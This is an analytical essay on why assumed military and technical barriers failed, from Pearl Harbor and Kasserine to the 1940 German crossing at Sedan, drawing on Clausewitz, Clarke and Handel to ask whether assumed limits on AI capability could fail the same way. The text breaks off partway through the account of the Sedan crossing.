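# Assumed barriers to military and technical advance: why they failed, and whether limits on AI have failed the same way

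## What it means to rely on a barrier

A planner makes a barrier assumption when they rely on a natural or technical obstacle, in place of other defences, to stop or slow a rival's capability. In February 1941, for example, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, advised the commander of the Pacific Fleet that aircraft needed at least 75 feet of water to drop a torpedo successfully. In the same letter, the Navy Department's *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), he wrote that Pearl Harbor's shallow water limited the need for anti-torpedo nets, which were heavy and would have crowded the anchorage.

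Planners have made the same kind of bet on rivers and forests, and on a rival's lack of uranium ore or trained engineers. Several of the best-known military bets failed within days. People who forecast or regulate artificial intelligence also bet this way when they assume that a type of system cannot learn a certain task or that a country without the best chips will fall behind.

### The parts of the assumption

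Planning requires assumptions. Marshall, in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a US military journal, quotes the official American definition of an assumption as something about the present situation or the future course of events that planners take as true in the absence of facts. Under the same doctrine, subordinate commanders treat a higher headquarters' assumptions as true until they have proof to the contrary, although they should challenge any that look unrealistic. The wording is modern, but it describes how a figure like Stark's can pass down a chain of command without anyone checking it again.

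In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan would have to change substantially once the assumption proved false, and "vulnerable" if plausible events could make it false during the life of the plan. The dangerous assumptions are both, and planners may not know that they hold them. RAND, the research institute where Dewar worked, describes his method as a way to find assumptions that an organisation's leaders have "forgotten" they were making.

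A barrier assumption has four parts, and a planner can be wrong about any one of them while being right about the rest:

- **What the obstacle should stop.** This might be a tank division, a torpedo attack or a first nuclear test.
- **The means by which the rival will try.** Stark's 75 feet was a figure for torpedoes as navies then dropped them. It had no bearing on bombs.
- **How long the obstacle should hold.** Planners often leave this unstated, which makes the assumption hard to check afterwards.
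- **What defence stands behind it.** This may be troops and guns, a reserve, a countermeasure in development, or nothing.

Planners easily make errors about means because they have to imagine the rival's options. Substitution occurs when the rival reaches the same end by a means that the estimate did not consider. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, give the example of cheap consumer drones built for aerial photography, which soldiers in Ukraine have used to scout, direct artillery and drop grenades. A planner who had correctly counted a small force's pilots and aircraft would still have missed the threat from the air.

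The fourth part is often missing when nobody examines the assumption. Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions* gives the example of the American plan for Iraq in 2003, which depended on Iraqi police and soldiers to keep order after the fall of Saddam Hussein. According to the history that the article quotes, the planners did not discuss a fallback. This case did not involve a barrier, but the same mechanism applies to barriers, because people do not prepare for the failure of something they have not noticed they depend on.

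### Absolute barriers, delay barriers and covering fire

An absolute barrier is an obstacle that planners believe makes an action impossible. Taken literally, the 75-foot figure meant that no torpedo attack could succeed in shallower water, which would make shallow water an absolute barrier. Stark himself wrote only that the depth limited the need for nets, not that it removed the need. A delay barrier is an obstacle that planners believe only slows an action. The usual example is a wide river with its bridges down. An attacker with boats and bridging equipment will eventually get across, so the river's value depends on what the defenders do in the meantime.

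This distinction determines where a planner should put troops. Troops behind an absolute barrier are wasted and should be stationed elsewhere, but a delay barrier is useless without troops to act during the delay. A planner who mistakes a delay barrier for an absolute one therefore overrates the obstacle and then removes the force that would have made it useful.

The U.S. Army field manual *Combined Arms Obstacle Integration* (1994) distinguishes several effects that a commander may want from an obstacle. To "fix" an attacker is to slow him inside a chosen area, so that the defenders have time to find and destroy him, or to break contact and withdraw. Engineers do this by spreading obstacles in depth and making each one look easy to pass, so that the attacker keeps trying. To "block" an attacker is to stop him along a particular route. Engineers do this by placing obstacles close behind one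 another across the full width of the route, using different kinds so that no single breaching technique can defeat them all.

These two effects correspond roughly to delay barriers and absolute barriers. But in the manual, both effects require obstacles and gunfire together, and blocking requires more intense fire. The scheme includes no absolute barrier that works alone. A planner who expects a forest alone to stop an army therefore expects more from it than army engineers expect from a minefield.

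A covered obstacle is one that defenders watch and can fire on. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Barriers, Obstacles, and Mine Warfare for Joint Operations* (2016) requires that obstacles be observed and covered by fire to stay effective, and that they be protected against an enemy who would bypass, breach or clear them. A U.S. Army manual illustrates the point with a minefield laid near the Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in February 1943 (misdated to 1942 in the manual). An American engineer lieutenant had orders to lay it, but nobody could tell him where it should go. After searching for most of the night, he picked a site in the dark, with twelve untrained men and no tools for burying mines. No American guns covered the site. German engineers removed the mines from the road, and their column drove on.

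In August 1950, an American regiment in Korea laid anti-tank mines close to its own infantry and aimed its artillery and mortars at the minefield in advance. When North Korean tanks halted and infantry came forward to clear a path, the Americans opened fire on both. In one night they destroyed eighteen tanks and four self-propelled guns and suffered light casualties.

The contrast is weak evidence. The Army chose the two stories to teach a lesson, and they differ in more than covering fire. The mines at Kasserine lay in plain sight on the road, while the regiment in Korea had tanks, artillery and time to prepare. The manual's general claim that obstacles rarely have much effect without fire rests on the professional judgement of people who build and breach them, not on a count of cases. It also concerns minefields, wire and ditches, so applying it to a mountain range or a shortage of ore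 is an analogy.

For a technical barrier, the closest equivalent to covering fire is monitoring the assumption that the barrier will hold. Dewar's method has three tools for this. Signposts are events that would show the assumption weakening, shaping actions help it hold, and hedging actions prepare for its failure. A government that relies on a rival's lack of some material can track the rival's mining and purchases, tighten export rules, and work on a defence against the weapon in case the rival builds one anyway. If it does none of this, its barrier is uncovered, much like the landmines near Kasserine.

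### Terrain, weapons and shortages

Barriers also differ in what they consist of. Terrain and water are the oldest kind. Both sides can survey them, and they change slowly apart from seasons and floods, but an attacker's ability to cross them can change faster.

Physical limits on a weapon, such as its range, its weight or the depth of water it needs, look like facts of nature and are partly facts of design. They describe the weapon as it stands, and engineers who want a different weapon can work on them. The Pearl Harbor case combined the two kinds. The harbour was about 45 feet deep, according to a letter from a local commander that the congressional report *Pearl Harbor Attack* cites, so the assumption amounted to a comparison:

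depth of the harbour (45 feet) < depth a torpedo needs (75 feet)

The left side was measured and would not change. Whether the barrier held therefore depended on the right side, which described British and American experience with their own torpedoes up to that month.

The remaining kind of barrier is a shortage, where the rival lacks a material, a piece of equipment or a skill. Shortages are harder to observe than a river because the planner has to judge both what a secretive rival has and what it could buy, steal, copy or invent. *The Danger of Technological Surprise*, by the military historian Con Crane, describes a supposed shortage of skill that did not exist. American leaders were shocked when Soviet-built MiG-15 jets appeared over Korea in November 1950, because in Crane's account no one had thought that the Soviet Union and its allies had the knowledge and skill to build such an aircraft.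 Within a year the MiGs had forced American B-29 bombers to stop flying by day. Congressional hearings pointed to captured German scientists and imported British jet engines, which would make this a case of substitution as well, with bought and captured knowledge replacing home-grown knowledge. Crane's "no one" is sweeping and he does not cite a written estimate, so the case illustrates this kind of barrier but does not establish how badly American leaders misjudged Soviet skill.

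Governments sometimes try to keep a rival ignorant through secrecy. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) retells a case from the Second World War that the strategist Michael Handel studied. Germany tested a form of chaff, metallic strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar, but ended the programme for fear that the British would hear of it. The British developed chaff anyway and used it against German radar. Handel concluded that it is more prudent to assume that an enemy knows as much as oneself. Following this rule can be expensive, however, because it means preparing for every weapon one can imagine.

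### Surprise in capability and surprise in time or place

Writers on military surprise often group very different events together. An attack may surprise its victim because it comes on an unexpected day or at an unexpected place, even if everyone knew about the weapons used. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe the 1968 Tet Offensive in Vietnam this way, since American analysts had seen the build-up but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. Technological surprise concerns what a rival can do. Langan Riekhof and Lin define strategic technological surprise as a development in technology that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions and forces a major response.

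Barrier assumptions mainly concern this second kind of surprise, but one event can involve both kinds. Langan Riekhof and Lin correctly list Pearl Harbor as a surprise of time and place, but an American officer who had guessed the exact hour of the attack could still have been surprised by the torpedoes if he believed the harbour was too shallow for them. The National Academies use "temporal surprise" to mean that a rival develops a technology faster than expected, rather than that an attack comes at an unexpected time.

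*Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010), a study for the Pentagon, concluded that the existence of a new technology rarely surprises armed forces. More often, they are surprised when a rival uses an old technology in a new way or finishes an expected one sooner than predicted. This was an expert panel's reading of past cases, not a count of them. If the panel was right, planners who rely on a barrier are most likely to be wrong about the means a rival will use or how long the barrier will hold, and they can be surprised even if they understand the relevant science well.

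### Terms from artificial intelligence

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability that any developer has reached, so which models count changes as new ones appear. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent by 2025. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to produce a model. It depends on the number and quality of a developer's chips and how long they run, so a government that wants to slow a rival's AI may restrict chip sales. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator judges that a system needs stronger safeguards. Below the threshold, the developer does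 without those safeguards and relies on the system's lack of ability, much as a military planner relies on a river as a barrier.

### What counts as failure

A barrier assumption has failed if planners relied on the barrier and it held for much less time than they had planned. Both conditions need evidence, and for reliance that evidence is a decision, such as sending troops elsewhere, leaving nets in storage or postponing a programme. An estimate that nobody acted on does not count as a failed assumption, even if it was wrong, because no defence depended on it.

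The second condition compares how long the barrier held with how long the planners expected it to hold. If they expected a river to hold for ten days and it held for nine, the ratio of actual to planned time is 0.9 and the barrier served its purpose. If it held for one day, the ratio is 0.1 and the assumption failed. There is no exact cut-off, so cases in the middle require judgement. For an absolute barrier, the planned time is the whole period the plan covers, so a crossing early in that period counts as a failure. Time is counted from the start of the attack for a terrain barrier. For a shortage, the count starts earlier, at the date of the estimate or embargo.

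A known weakness of this test is that it catches planners who committed themselves to a number but misses those who were vague. It also excludes some famous disasters. If a river held for the ten days that the planners expected but the reserves never moved, the barrier did not fail, even though the defence did. A failed barrier also does not prove that the planner reasoned badly. An obstacle with a nine-in-ten chance of holding will still give way one time in ten, and someone who relied on it after weighing the alternatives may have made the right choice.

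## Three explanations of why barriers fail

Writers who have studied failed barriers disagree about how far to blame the planners who relied on them. On the misjudgement view, barriers fail because planners reason badly about them. On the delay view, an obstacle can only slow an opponent, and it fails when the defence behind it is weak or slow to react. On the selection view, most barriers hold, and people remember the failures because they lead to lost battles. These writers seldom argue with one another directly, and several give evidence that supports a view they don't hold.

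### The misjudgement view

The British science writer Arthur C. Clarke gave this view its best-known form in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which collects eminent scientists' claims that some invention was impossible. He sorted their errors into two kinds. The first is the "failure of nerve", in which a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot see the conclusion that follows from them. Clarke describes it in a chapter that a blog has reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). The next chapter, reprinted as *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future* (2017), describes the "failure of imagination", in which the forecaster has the known facts right, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster does not admit that it might exist.

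A calculation from 1926 shows how a failure of nerve works. Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that shooting a projectile to the Moon was "basically impossible". He worked out that each gram needs 15,180 calories of energy to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine yields fewer than 1,500:

energy available ÷ energy needed < 1,500 ÷ 15,180 ≈ 0.1

Clarke accepts Bickerton's arithmetic but rejects his conclusion. The fuel does not have to escape from the Earth with the payload, so the ratio means only that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of nitroglycerine, and more once the rocket's own weight is included. Bickerton mistook this fuel requirement for an absolute barrier.

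In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke puts the correct figure at very roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he had assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground. Better figures had been available in print for years, some from the Smithsonian Institution.

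Clarke calls failures of imagination "less blameworthy". The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Scientists later did this with the spectroscope, an instrument that splits light into its colours, and within half a century of Comte's death such work made up most of astronomy. Clarke does not blame Comte for failing to foresee the spectroscope, but Comte was wrong to say "never" when he had grounds to say only that nobody yet knew a way.

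If Bickerton's kind of error is typical, failed estimates were unreasonable when they were made, and a competent critic could have found the flaw. If Comte's kind is typical, the estimates may have been the best available, and the mistake was to treat them as certain.

Clarke's evidence has an obvious gap. He chose his cases because the forecasts in them turned out wrong, so they cannot show how often scientists are wrong when they call something impossible. He nevertheless concludes that when a distinguished but elderly scientist does so, the scientist is "very probably wrong". A forecaster who follows this advice will make the opposite mistake more often, and Clarke sometimes did. In a magazine article from about 1970, Clarke wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001, and that within a couple of decades families would take delivery of a month's dehydrated meals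 at a time. (He also expected a home console with a screen and keyboard that would connect to a global electronic library, which was a good forecast apart from the ten years he allowed for the console.)

Historians have made a similar argument about armies, with the fall of France in 1940 as their main case. Marc Bloch, a French historian who served as a staff officer in that campaign, wrote *Strange Defeat* within months of it. He concluded that French leaders "were incapable of thinking in terms of a new war" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Strange defeat*, 2022). He also thought that staff officers were poor at seeing things from other people's point of view, mostly because they lacked imagination and not out of contempt.

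Bloch also blamed the army's organisation. Officers at headquarters and officers in the field led separate careers, and neither group knew what the other was taking for granted. He favoured rotating small groups of officers between the two, but senior generals disliked frequent changes of staff. A false assumption can last a long time in such an army, even among intelligent officers, because those who could correct it never meet those who hold it. Bloch had to rely on his own experience for much of this. A lecture from Trinity College Dublin points out that he had no access to the archives and that his book cannot be definitive.

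The American historian Ernest May returned to the question in *Strange Victory* (2000). According to the book's jacket, German forces were measurably inferior to those of France and its allies, even in tanks. According to Publishers Weekly's review, May rejects both moral decay and military ineffectiveness as explanations, and the Allies had more than enough evidence to look towards the Ardennes, the forest through which the main German attack came. On this account, the Allies could have won with the forces and information they had, but their judgement failed.

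But May's findings also make the French estimate look less foolish. Germany's top military leaders considered the attack a long-odds gamble, and according to Kirkus Reviews, May found that hardly anyone except Hitler believed France could lose. If generals who knew the German plan doubted it would work, French generals who did not know it had some excuse for confidence. The stronger charge against the French is that they did not recheck their estimate as new evidence came in.

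Such errors can be located using the three stages into which the strategist Michael Handel, who studied Germany's abandoned work on chaff, divides intelligence work in *Intelligence and the Problem of Strategic Surprise* (1984). The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, and persuading leaders to accept the result. Campbell's mistake was in analysis, since the information was in a library. In an army, analysts may get the answer right and still fail to persuade leaders to change the plan. Handel doubted that better methods could prevent surprise entirely. His definition of technological surprise, in a 1987 article, includes cases where the victim knows about a weapon but has not had time to develop a countermeasure. The delay view emphasises this kind of failure, in which the victim judges the rival correctly but reacts too late.

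### The delay view

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz set out this view in Book VI of *On War* (1832). He writes that the main question in defending mountains is whether the resistance should be "relative or absolute", meaning whether it must only last for a time or must end in a decisive victory. Mountains are very good for delaying an attacker, because they slow every movement and cause him casualties. They are generally bad for winning a battle, because a defender who wants to win must eventually counter-attack, and then the ground slows the defender as well.

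Clausewitz gives the example of a small post with a ravine on each side. The enemy can still go round the post, but doing so might take half a day. That delay is useful only if help is on the way, the post has to hold for only a short time, or its garrison is strong enough to fight the enemy alone.

Because such posts were strong, eighteenth-century commanders strung ten or fifteen of them across the mountains and assumed that nobody could pass through the roadless ground in between. Clausewitz says they confused "roadless" with "impassable". Infantry could usually get through, and artillery often could too. Attackers learned to mass their troops against a single post and break the line there.

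In *Defense of Rivers and Streams*, another chapter of the same book, Clausewitz puts numbers on the argument. Suppose the enemy needs 24 hours to build a bridge and can ferry 20,000 men across by other means in that time. If the defenders can bring 20,000 men to the crossing in twelve hours, they will meet only half of those attackers:

attackers across after 12 hours = 20,000 × 12 ÷ 24 = 10,000

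This gives the defenders the two-to-one superiority that Clausewitz thinks they need. Troops can march about twenty miles in twelve hours, so 20,000 men can guard forty miles of river, twenty in each direction, and 60,000 can guard 120 miles. The size of the attacking army does not matter as long as it is at least as large as the defending one, because only the men who have crossed can fight.

The river contributes very little to this result without the defenders' march. If the defenders take 18 hours to arrive, 15,000 attackers are across and their advantage over the attackers falls to four to three. If they take 24 hours, the attackers have finished the bridge. An attacker who learns to build the bridge in 12 hours also wins, even if the defenders march as planned.

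Clausewitz compares a river to a tool made of hard, brittle material, which either withstands the heaviest blow or falls to pieces. In mountains a defender can fall back from one position to the next, but a river offers no further line of resistance once the enemy has crossed it at any point. He warns against defending a river out of fear of open battle, in the hope that its width will stop the enemy. He writes that a defender who has no other advantage should not expect a river to save him.

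The army engineers' rule about covering fire is based on the same idea. A contractor's report for the U.S. Army's behavioural research institute (ARI) adds that the commander who will fight the battle should be responsible for the obstacles. But near Kasserine, an engineer lieutenant had to choose the site himself.

Some of the best evidence for the delay view comes from the historians who blame misjudgement. Bloch complained that "the metronome at headquarters was always set at too slow a beat", and he thought that troops in the field adapted to the German pace no better than their staffs did. In The Spectator (1949), a reviewer of his book remembered meeting French artillery officers before the war who were testing howitzers that could travel across country at forty kilometres an hour. When the reviewer asked how many generals could think at forty, a young officer answered that they would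 be lucky to find one who could think at five. The reviewer published this memory after the defeat, so hindsight may have coloured it. In May's account, German intelligence officers expected the French and British high commands to respond slowly to a large surprise attack. The German plan thus depended on Allied slowness at least as much as on Allied beliefs about the Ardennes.

Bloch's proposed remedy would also satisfy an engineer. Understanding Society quotes his argument that a few mobile, camouflaged groups with machine-guns and anti-tank guns, placed along the main roads the Germans were using, might have inflicted heavy losses on the invader. He argued that France did not need a continuous line hundreds of kilometres long, which was almost impossible to man and easy to pierce.

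The delay view is too easy to apply after the event. Whenever a barrier fails, someone can say that the defence was too thin or too slow, because a stronger and faster one would have won. The view can be tested only if the planners wrote down beforehand how long the obstacle should hold and how soon the reserve would arrive. Clausewitz does this in his river example, but few of the planners he criticises did.

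Clausewitz does not hold the view in its purest form either. He allows that a crossing may be impossible where a river is very wide and other conditions favour the defender. In *Defense of Rivers and Streams-Continued*, he adds that an important river valley generally helps the defence even if nobody defends the river. The view is also harder to apply to technology. A general can shell a crossing, but a government usually can do little to a foreign laboratory, so its best use of a delay is to prepare its own countermeasures.

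### The selection view

The third explanation, which also starts from Clausewitz, is that a barrier's successes may never enter the record. He writes that a break in the terrain raises so many doubts in the attacker's mind that in "ninety-nine cases out of a hundred" the attacker will cancel the operation unless there are urgent reasons to proceed. The figure is rhetorical, but when a commander does consider an attack and abandon it, there is no battle for historians to describe.

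Clausewitz does describe one success that left a trace. After losing at Leipzig in 1813, Napoleon had 40,000 to 50,000 men left to hold the Rhine between Mannheim and Nijmegen, which was far too few. He spread them along the bank anyway, as if he meant to fight there. The allies stopped and waited six weeks for reinforcements. Clausewitz believes that without this show of resistance, they would have marched straight to Paris.

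A little arithmetic shows how badly a biased record could mislead. Let *f* be the true share of barriers that fail, *a* the chance that a failure gets into the histories, and *b* the chance that a success does. Then:

failures as a share of recorded cases = *fa* ÷ (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*)

Suppose 20 barriers in 100 fail, and histories include every failure but only one success in ten. Readers will then find 20 failures and 8 successes, and will conclude that about 71 per cent of barriers fail when the true figure is 20 per cent. These invented numbers show that a low failure rate can still produce a long list of disasters, but we can't tell whether the actual rate is low because nobody knows *b*.

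Anyone arguing that barriers usually hold can cite the sea as a large example. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that the "stopping power of water" sharply limits the force an army can bring against a great power on the far shore. A fleet can land only part of an army at a time, while the defender can rush troops to the beaches by rail and road. In the wars he surveys, from 1792 onward, no rival invaded Britain or the United States while they were great powers, but armies repeatedly invaded France and Russia, almost always over land.

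Mearsheimer accepts that armies can cross the sea, as the Allies did in Normandy in 1944. He attributes their success to their control of the air and to most of the German army being in the east. But this explanation would also fit Clausewitz's view, since the sea stopped invaders when a strong defender stood behind it and failed to stop them when the defender was busy elsewhere. Britain, too, had a powerful navy as well as the Channel. Mearsheimer's cases therefore show that some defended obstacles hold for centuries, but not how well the same water would have stopped invaders if nobody had guarded it.

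The closest argument about artificial intelligence is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They separate inventing new AI methods from three later stages, which are developing products, getting individuals and firms to adopt them, and making the wider institutional changes that make a technology productive. They accept that methods may advance quickly but expect the later stages to take decades, as they did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they also rebuilt their factories and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly in fields such as medicine, where errors can cause serious harm and regulators demand evidence.

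This supports the selection view only in part. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an obstacle that slows the use of AI, and they do not predict that AI systems will be unable to do particular tasks. They could therefore be right about the economy even if every supposed limit on AI capability proved false. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks is also little guide to how quickly the fastest adopter will move. A criminal group or an intelligence service does not have to wait for a hospital's approval procedure, and a planner worried about an attack cares more about the first serious user than the average one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient, which in effect means using the delay to prepare.

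### How to tell the explanations apart

The three views lead to different expectations about a barrier that has failed:

| Question about the case | Misjudgement view | Delay view | Selection view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the estimate unreasonable at the time? | Yes. Contrary evidence existed, or the planners claimed too much certainty | Not necessarily. Even a correct estimate of the delay does not help a slow defence | Usually not. The planners relied on something that normally works |
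| Did anyone defend the obstacle? | Perhaps thinly, because the planners trusted it too much | No, or the defenders reacted too late | Possibly. Even a well-defended barrier sometimes fails |
| Did comparable barriers hold? | Yes, where planners tested their assumptions | Yes, where defenders covered them and used the time | Yes, in most cases, including many that nobody recorded |

A single case may fit more than one explanation. If planners overestimate how well a forest will stop an attack and therefore leave few troops behind it, both the misjudgement view and the delay view explain the result. They differ on which error to correct, since the remedy is better analysts under the misjudgement view and faster reserves under the delay view. Five points of fact can help to tell the explanations apart.

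One explanation is that the planners thought the barrier was absolute. Clarke's scientists did, and so did the commanders who assumed that mountains without roads were impassable. But if the surviving plans estimate how many days the barrier would hold, the planners knew it would only cause a delay, and the question is whether they misjudged its length or failed to use it. Where they stationed their reserves is better evidence of what they believed than what they said later.

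Another question is whether they could have known better. The answer differs between the two halves of Clarke's theory. Critics of Campbell can point to a paper that was in a library, but critics of Comte can only point to an instrument he could not have known about. For a military estimate, the equivalent of that paper is a file or test result that the planners could have seen before the attack. The delay view does not depend on finding such evidence, because an army that reacts too slowly will lose even if its estimate was perfect.

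Investigators can also ask whether the barrier or its defence failed. They can get a rough answer by comparing three times: how long the planners expected the barrier to hold, how long it held, and how long the defenders took to arrive. In Clausewitz's example, the planners expect the enemy to need 24 hours to bridge a river, and the defenders need to arrive within twelve. If the enemy finishes the bridge in nine hours, the barrier has failed. If the bridge takes the full 24 hours but the defenders arrive after thirty, the river held as long as expected and the defence failed. The two failures are harder to separate in real cases, because an attacker builds faster when not under fire.

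The views also lead to different expectations about whether shortages last longer as barriers than terrain does. Clarke believed that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough, which suggests that a determined rival will overcome any shortage. But he gave no time limit, and one of his own examples took more than a century. Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819, but Clarke explains that nobody could make cogs and gears precisely enough for his machine, and working computers did not arrive until the 1940s. A lack of money may have prolonged the wait, since the blog's editor notes that the Astronomer Royal told the British government in 1842 that the machine was worthless. No rival power was relying on Babbage to fail, so this was not a barrier assumption, but it shows that a missing manufacturing skill can hold people back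 for far longer than any river has held back an army. Supporters of the misjudgement view can reply that shortages are harder to see than rivers, so planners are likely to misjudge them more often.

How often barriers hold depends on what one counts. Clausewitz writes that successful defences of rivers are "fairly rare" in history, yet he also thinks that obstacles persuade most attackers not to try. Both can be true, because the first claim covers only attacks that took place, while the second includes attacks that commanders considered and gave up. A planner whose enemy has already decided to cross needs the first figure, but judging whether the enemy will come at all requires the second, which is much harder to find.

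## Was the barrier thought absolute? The Ardennes and the Meuse in 1940

On 10 May 1940 Germany attacked the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France. The Allies sent their best forces north into Belgium to meet what they thought was the main attack. The strongest German tank force went further south, through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Luxembourg and southern Belgium. The River Meuse runs behind the forest, past the French town of Sedan. German troops crossed the river there on 13 May. By 20 May their tanks had reached the Channel coast and cut off the Allied armies in the north.

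The speeches, estimates and orders of French commanders suggest that most of them expected the Ardennes and the Meuse to delay the Germans, but badly overestimated how long the delay would last. Popular accounts often attribute the surprise to a belief in an absolute barrier, which would have been the same mistake Bickerton made about the Moon rocket. Air Force Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018), for example, says that the French gave the Ardennes the lowest priority for defence because they regarded the forest as "impenetrable".

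### What the French expected

Marshal Philippe Pétain, who is usually credited with calling the Ardennes "impenetrable", did not think the forest impassable. In March 1934, as minister of war, he told the Senate's army committee that the Ardennes were impenetrable if the army made special arrangements there, such as demolitions and blockhouses. He added that French troops would catch any enemy forces that got through as they came out of the woods. On those conditions, he judged that the sector was not dangerous.

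By 1940 Pétain's conditions no longer held. Most of the forest lies outside France, so the French needed Belgian help to block its roads, but after 1936 Belgium was neutral. *Contingency Plans for War in Western Europe, 1920-1940* (Jacobsen, Levine and Schwabe, 1985) reports that the Belgian army moved towards a plan to give up two-thirds of the country to an invader and save itself for the defence of a shorter line. The Belgians would therefore leave the Ardennes early.

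General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief in 1940, called the Meuse Europe's best tank obstacle. The remark ranked the river above other obstacles but did not mean that nobody could cross it.

In June 1934, at least one French general expected to have time to react to an attack in the north. The French Senate's *Procès-verbaux du 1er juin au 6 juillet 1934* (1934) record a finance committee hearing on money for fortifications. Senator Hirschauer, a general, argued that garrisons close to the German border had to be able to man their forts within minutes in case the Nazis attacked without warning, but that in the north there would be enough time to bring garrisons up from the rear. Gamelin told the same hearing that the army did not intend to build a continuous line in the north, which would have cost far more than the 295 million francs left for it. Neither man mentioned the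 Ardennes by name, and only Hirschauer spoke of time, so this is weak evidence of what the army as a whole believed.

The German historian Frieser (2013) reports in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that the French army's staff expected the Germans to need five to nine days to get through the Ardennes and about two weeks to reach the Meuse. The staff reasoned from the First World War, when an army attacking across a defended river needed heavy guns to silence the defenders on the far bank. The Germans would have to bring those guns and their shells along a few winding forest roads. Even after German tanks had reached the river, the staff of the French corps at Sedan estimated that the Germans needed another four to six days to bring up the guns and shells.

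General André-Gaston Prételat, who was due to command the French Second Army in a war, had reached a very different figure after an exercise he ran in 1938. In it, Germany attacked through the Ardennes with seven divisions and two tank brigades. The French side collapsed so completely that officers hesitated to publish the result, for fear of its effect on morale. Prételat concluded that the Germans would need at most 60 hours to reach the Meuse and one more day to cross it, and colleagues accused him of pessimism.

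### The timetable in hours

The German attack began at 05:35 on 10 May, German time. The leading tanks came up to the Meuse near Sedan on the afternoon of 12 May, and the assault across the river began at 16:00 on 13 May:

time to the assault = 3 × 24 hours + 10 hours 25 minutes ≈ 82 hours

The Germans began crossing the Meuse more than a day later than some accounts state. Those accounts put the crossing 57 hours after the attack began, three hours sooner than Prételat had allowed for reaching the river. That would have been 14:35 on 12 May, which fits the arrival of the first tanks.

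| Source of the figure | Reaching the Meuse | Crossing the Meuse |
|---|---|---|
| French staff | About 14 days | Later than that |
| Prételat, 1938 | 60 hours | 84 hours |
| Actual, May 1940 | About 57 hours | Assault at 82 hours, bridge for tanks at about 90 |

The Germans took 57 hours, or 2.4 days, to reach the river, which gives two very different ratios of actual to planned time:

against the staff's two weeks: 2.4 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.17

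against Prételat's estimate: 57 ÷ 60 = 0.95

The barrier fell far short of the staff's estimate but almost exactly matched Prételat's. Both estimates were of the same terrain, so the failure lay in the staff's estimate and the plans that depended on it.

The staff's estimate was not absurd, however, because Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff and most senior planner, shared it. He knew the German plan and the state of the German army far better than any French officer did. General Heinz Guderian, who commanded the three tank divisions heading for Sedan, wanted to reach the Meuse in three days and cross on the fourth. When Guderian proposed a similarly early crossing at a war game in February 1940, Halder thought it senseless. He did not believe a proper attack across the river could begin before the ninth or tenth day.

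### The march through the forest

The German advance nearly broke down before it reached the river. General Ewald von Kleist's tank group, which included Guderian's corps, had about 41,000 vehicles and only four main routes through the Ardennes. Units strayed onto one another's roads and blocked them. By 13 May the queue of vehicles stretched back roughly 250 kilometres, almost to the Rhine. A determined air attack on those roads could have done great damage. French pilots had reported long columns in the forest, but Allied commanders were focused on the north and sent most of their bombers there.

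Troops on the ground also missed a chance to slow the German advance. Near the village of Bodange, where Belgian soldiers had blown up the road and stayed to fire on it, a single company held up one of Guderian's divisions for much of the first day. In most other places the Belgians carried out their demolitions and then left, as their plan required, so German engineers could clear the roads without being shot at. French cavalry entered the Ardennes to delay the Germans but soon fell back to the Meuse.

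These incidents give some support to the French staff's estimate of how long a defended forest could delay an attack. With few roads, blown bridges and defenders at each obstacle, the Ardennes might well have held Kleist for five days or more. But on most of the routes the Germans took, the forest was barely defended.

### The crossing at Sedan

French commanders relied on the Meuse to protect Sedan and put their effort into defending the ground nearby. The Maginot Line, the chain of forts along the German border, ended 20 kilometres east of Sedan, and the open country in between had no major natural obstacle. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*, which reprints Frieser's account, explains that the generals concentrated on strengthening this stretch because the river seemed to protect Sedan itself. They assigned Sedan a single second-rate division, the 55th.

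The French did some work to fortify Sedan. Builders added 61 bunkers to the 42 that stood there before the war, although many still lacked steel shutters for their gun ports and some had no door. In March 1940 Pierre Taittinger, a member of parliament, inspected the sector and warned that the army relied far too much on the forest and the river. General Charles Huntziger, who commanded the Second Army, replied that Sedan needed no urgent measures. But in April he asked for four more divisions to work on his defences, and his superiors refused. On 7 May he said he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there.

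The German attack on 13 May had several stages.

Much of Guderian's artillery was stuck on the forest roads, and he had 141 guns against the defenders' 174. The French method would have required him to wait, but he began the assault with aircraft instead. Almost 1,500 were available, including some 250 dive-bombers, and they attacked for most of the day. The bombs destroyed few bunkers, but they cut telephone lines and drove French gunners away from their guns. The gunners had already missed their best opportunity, when German troops massed in view on the far bank. They had orders to save shells because the corps staff assumed the attack was still days away.

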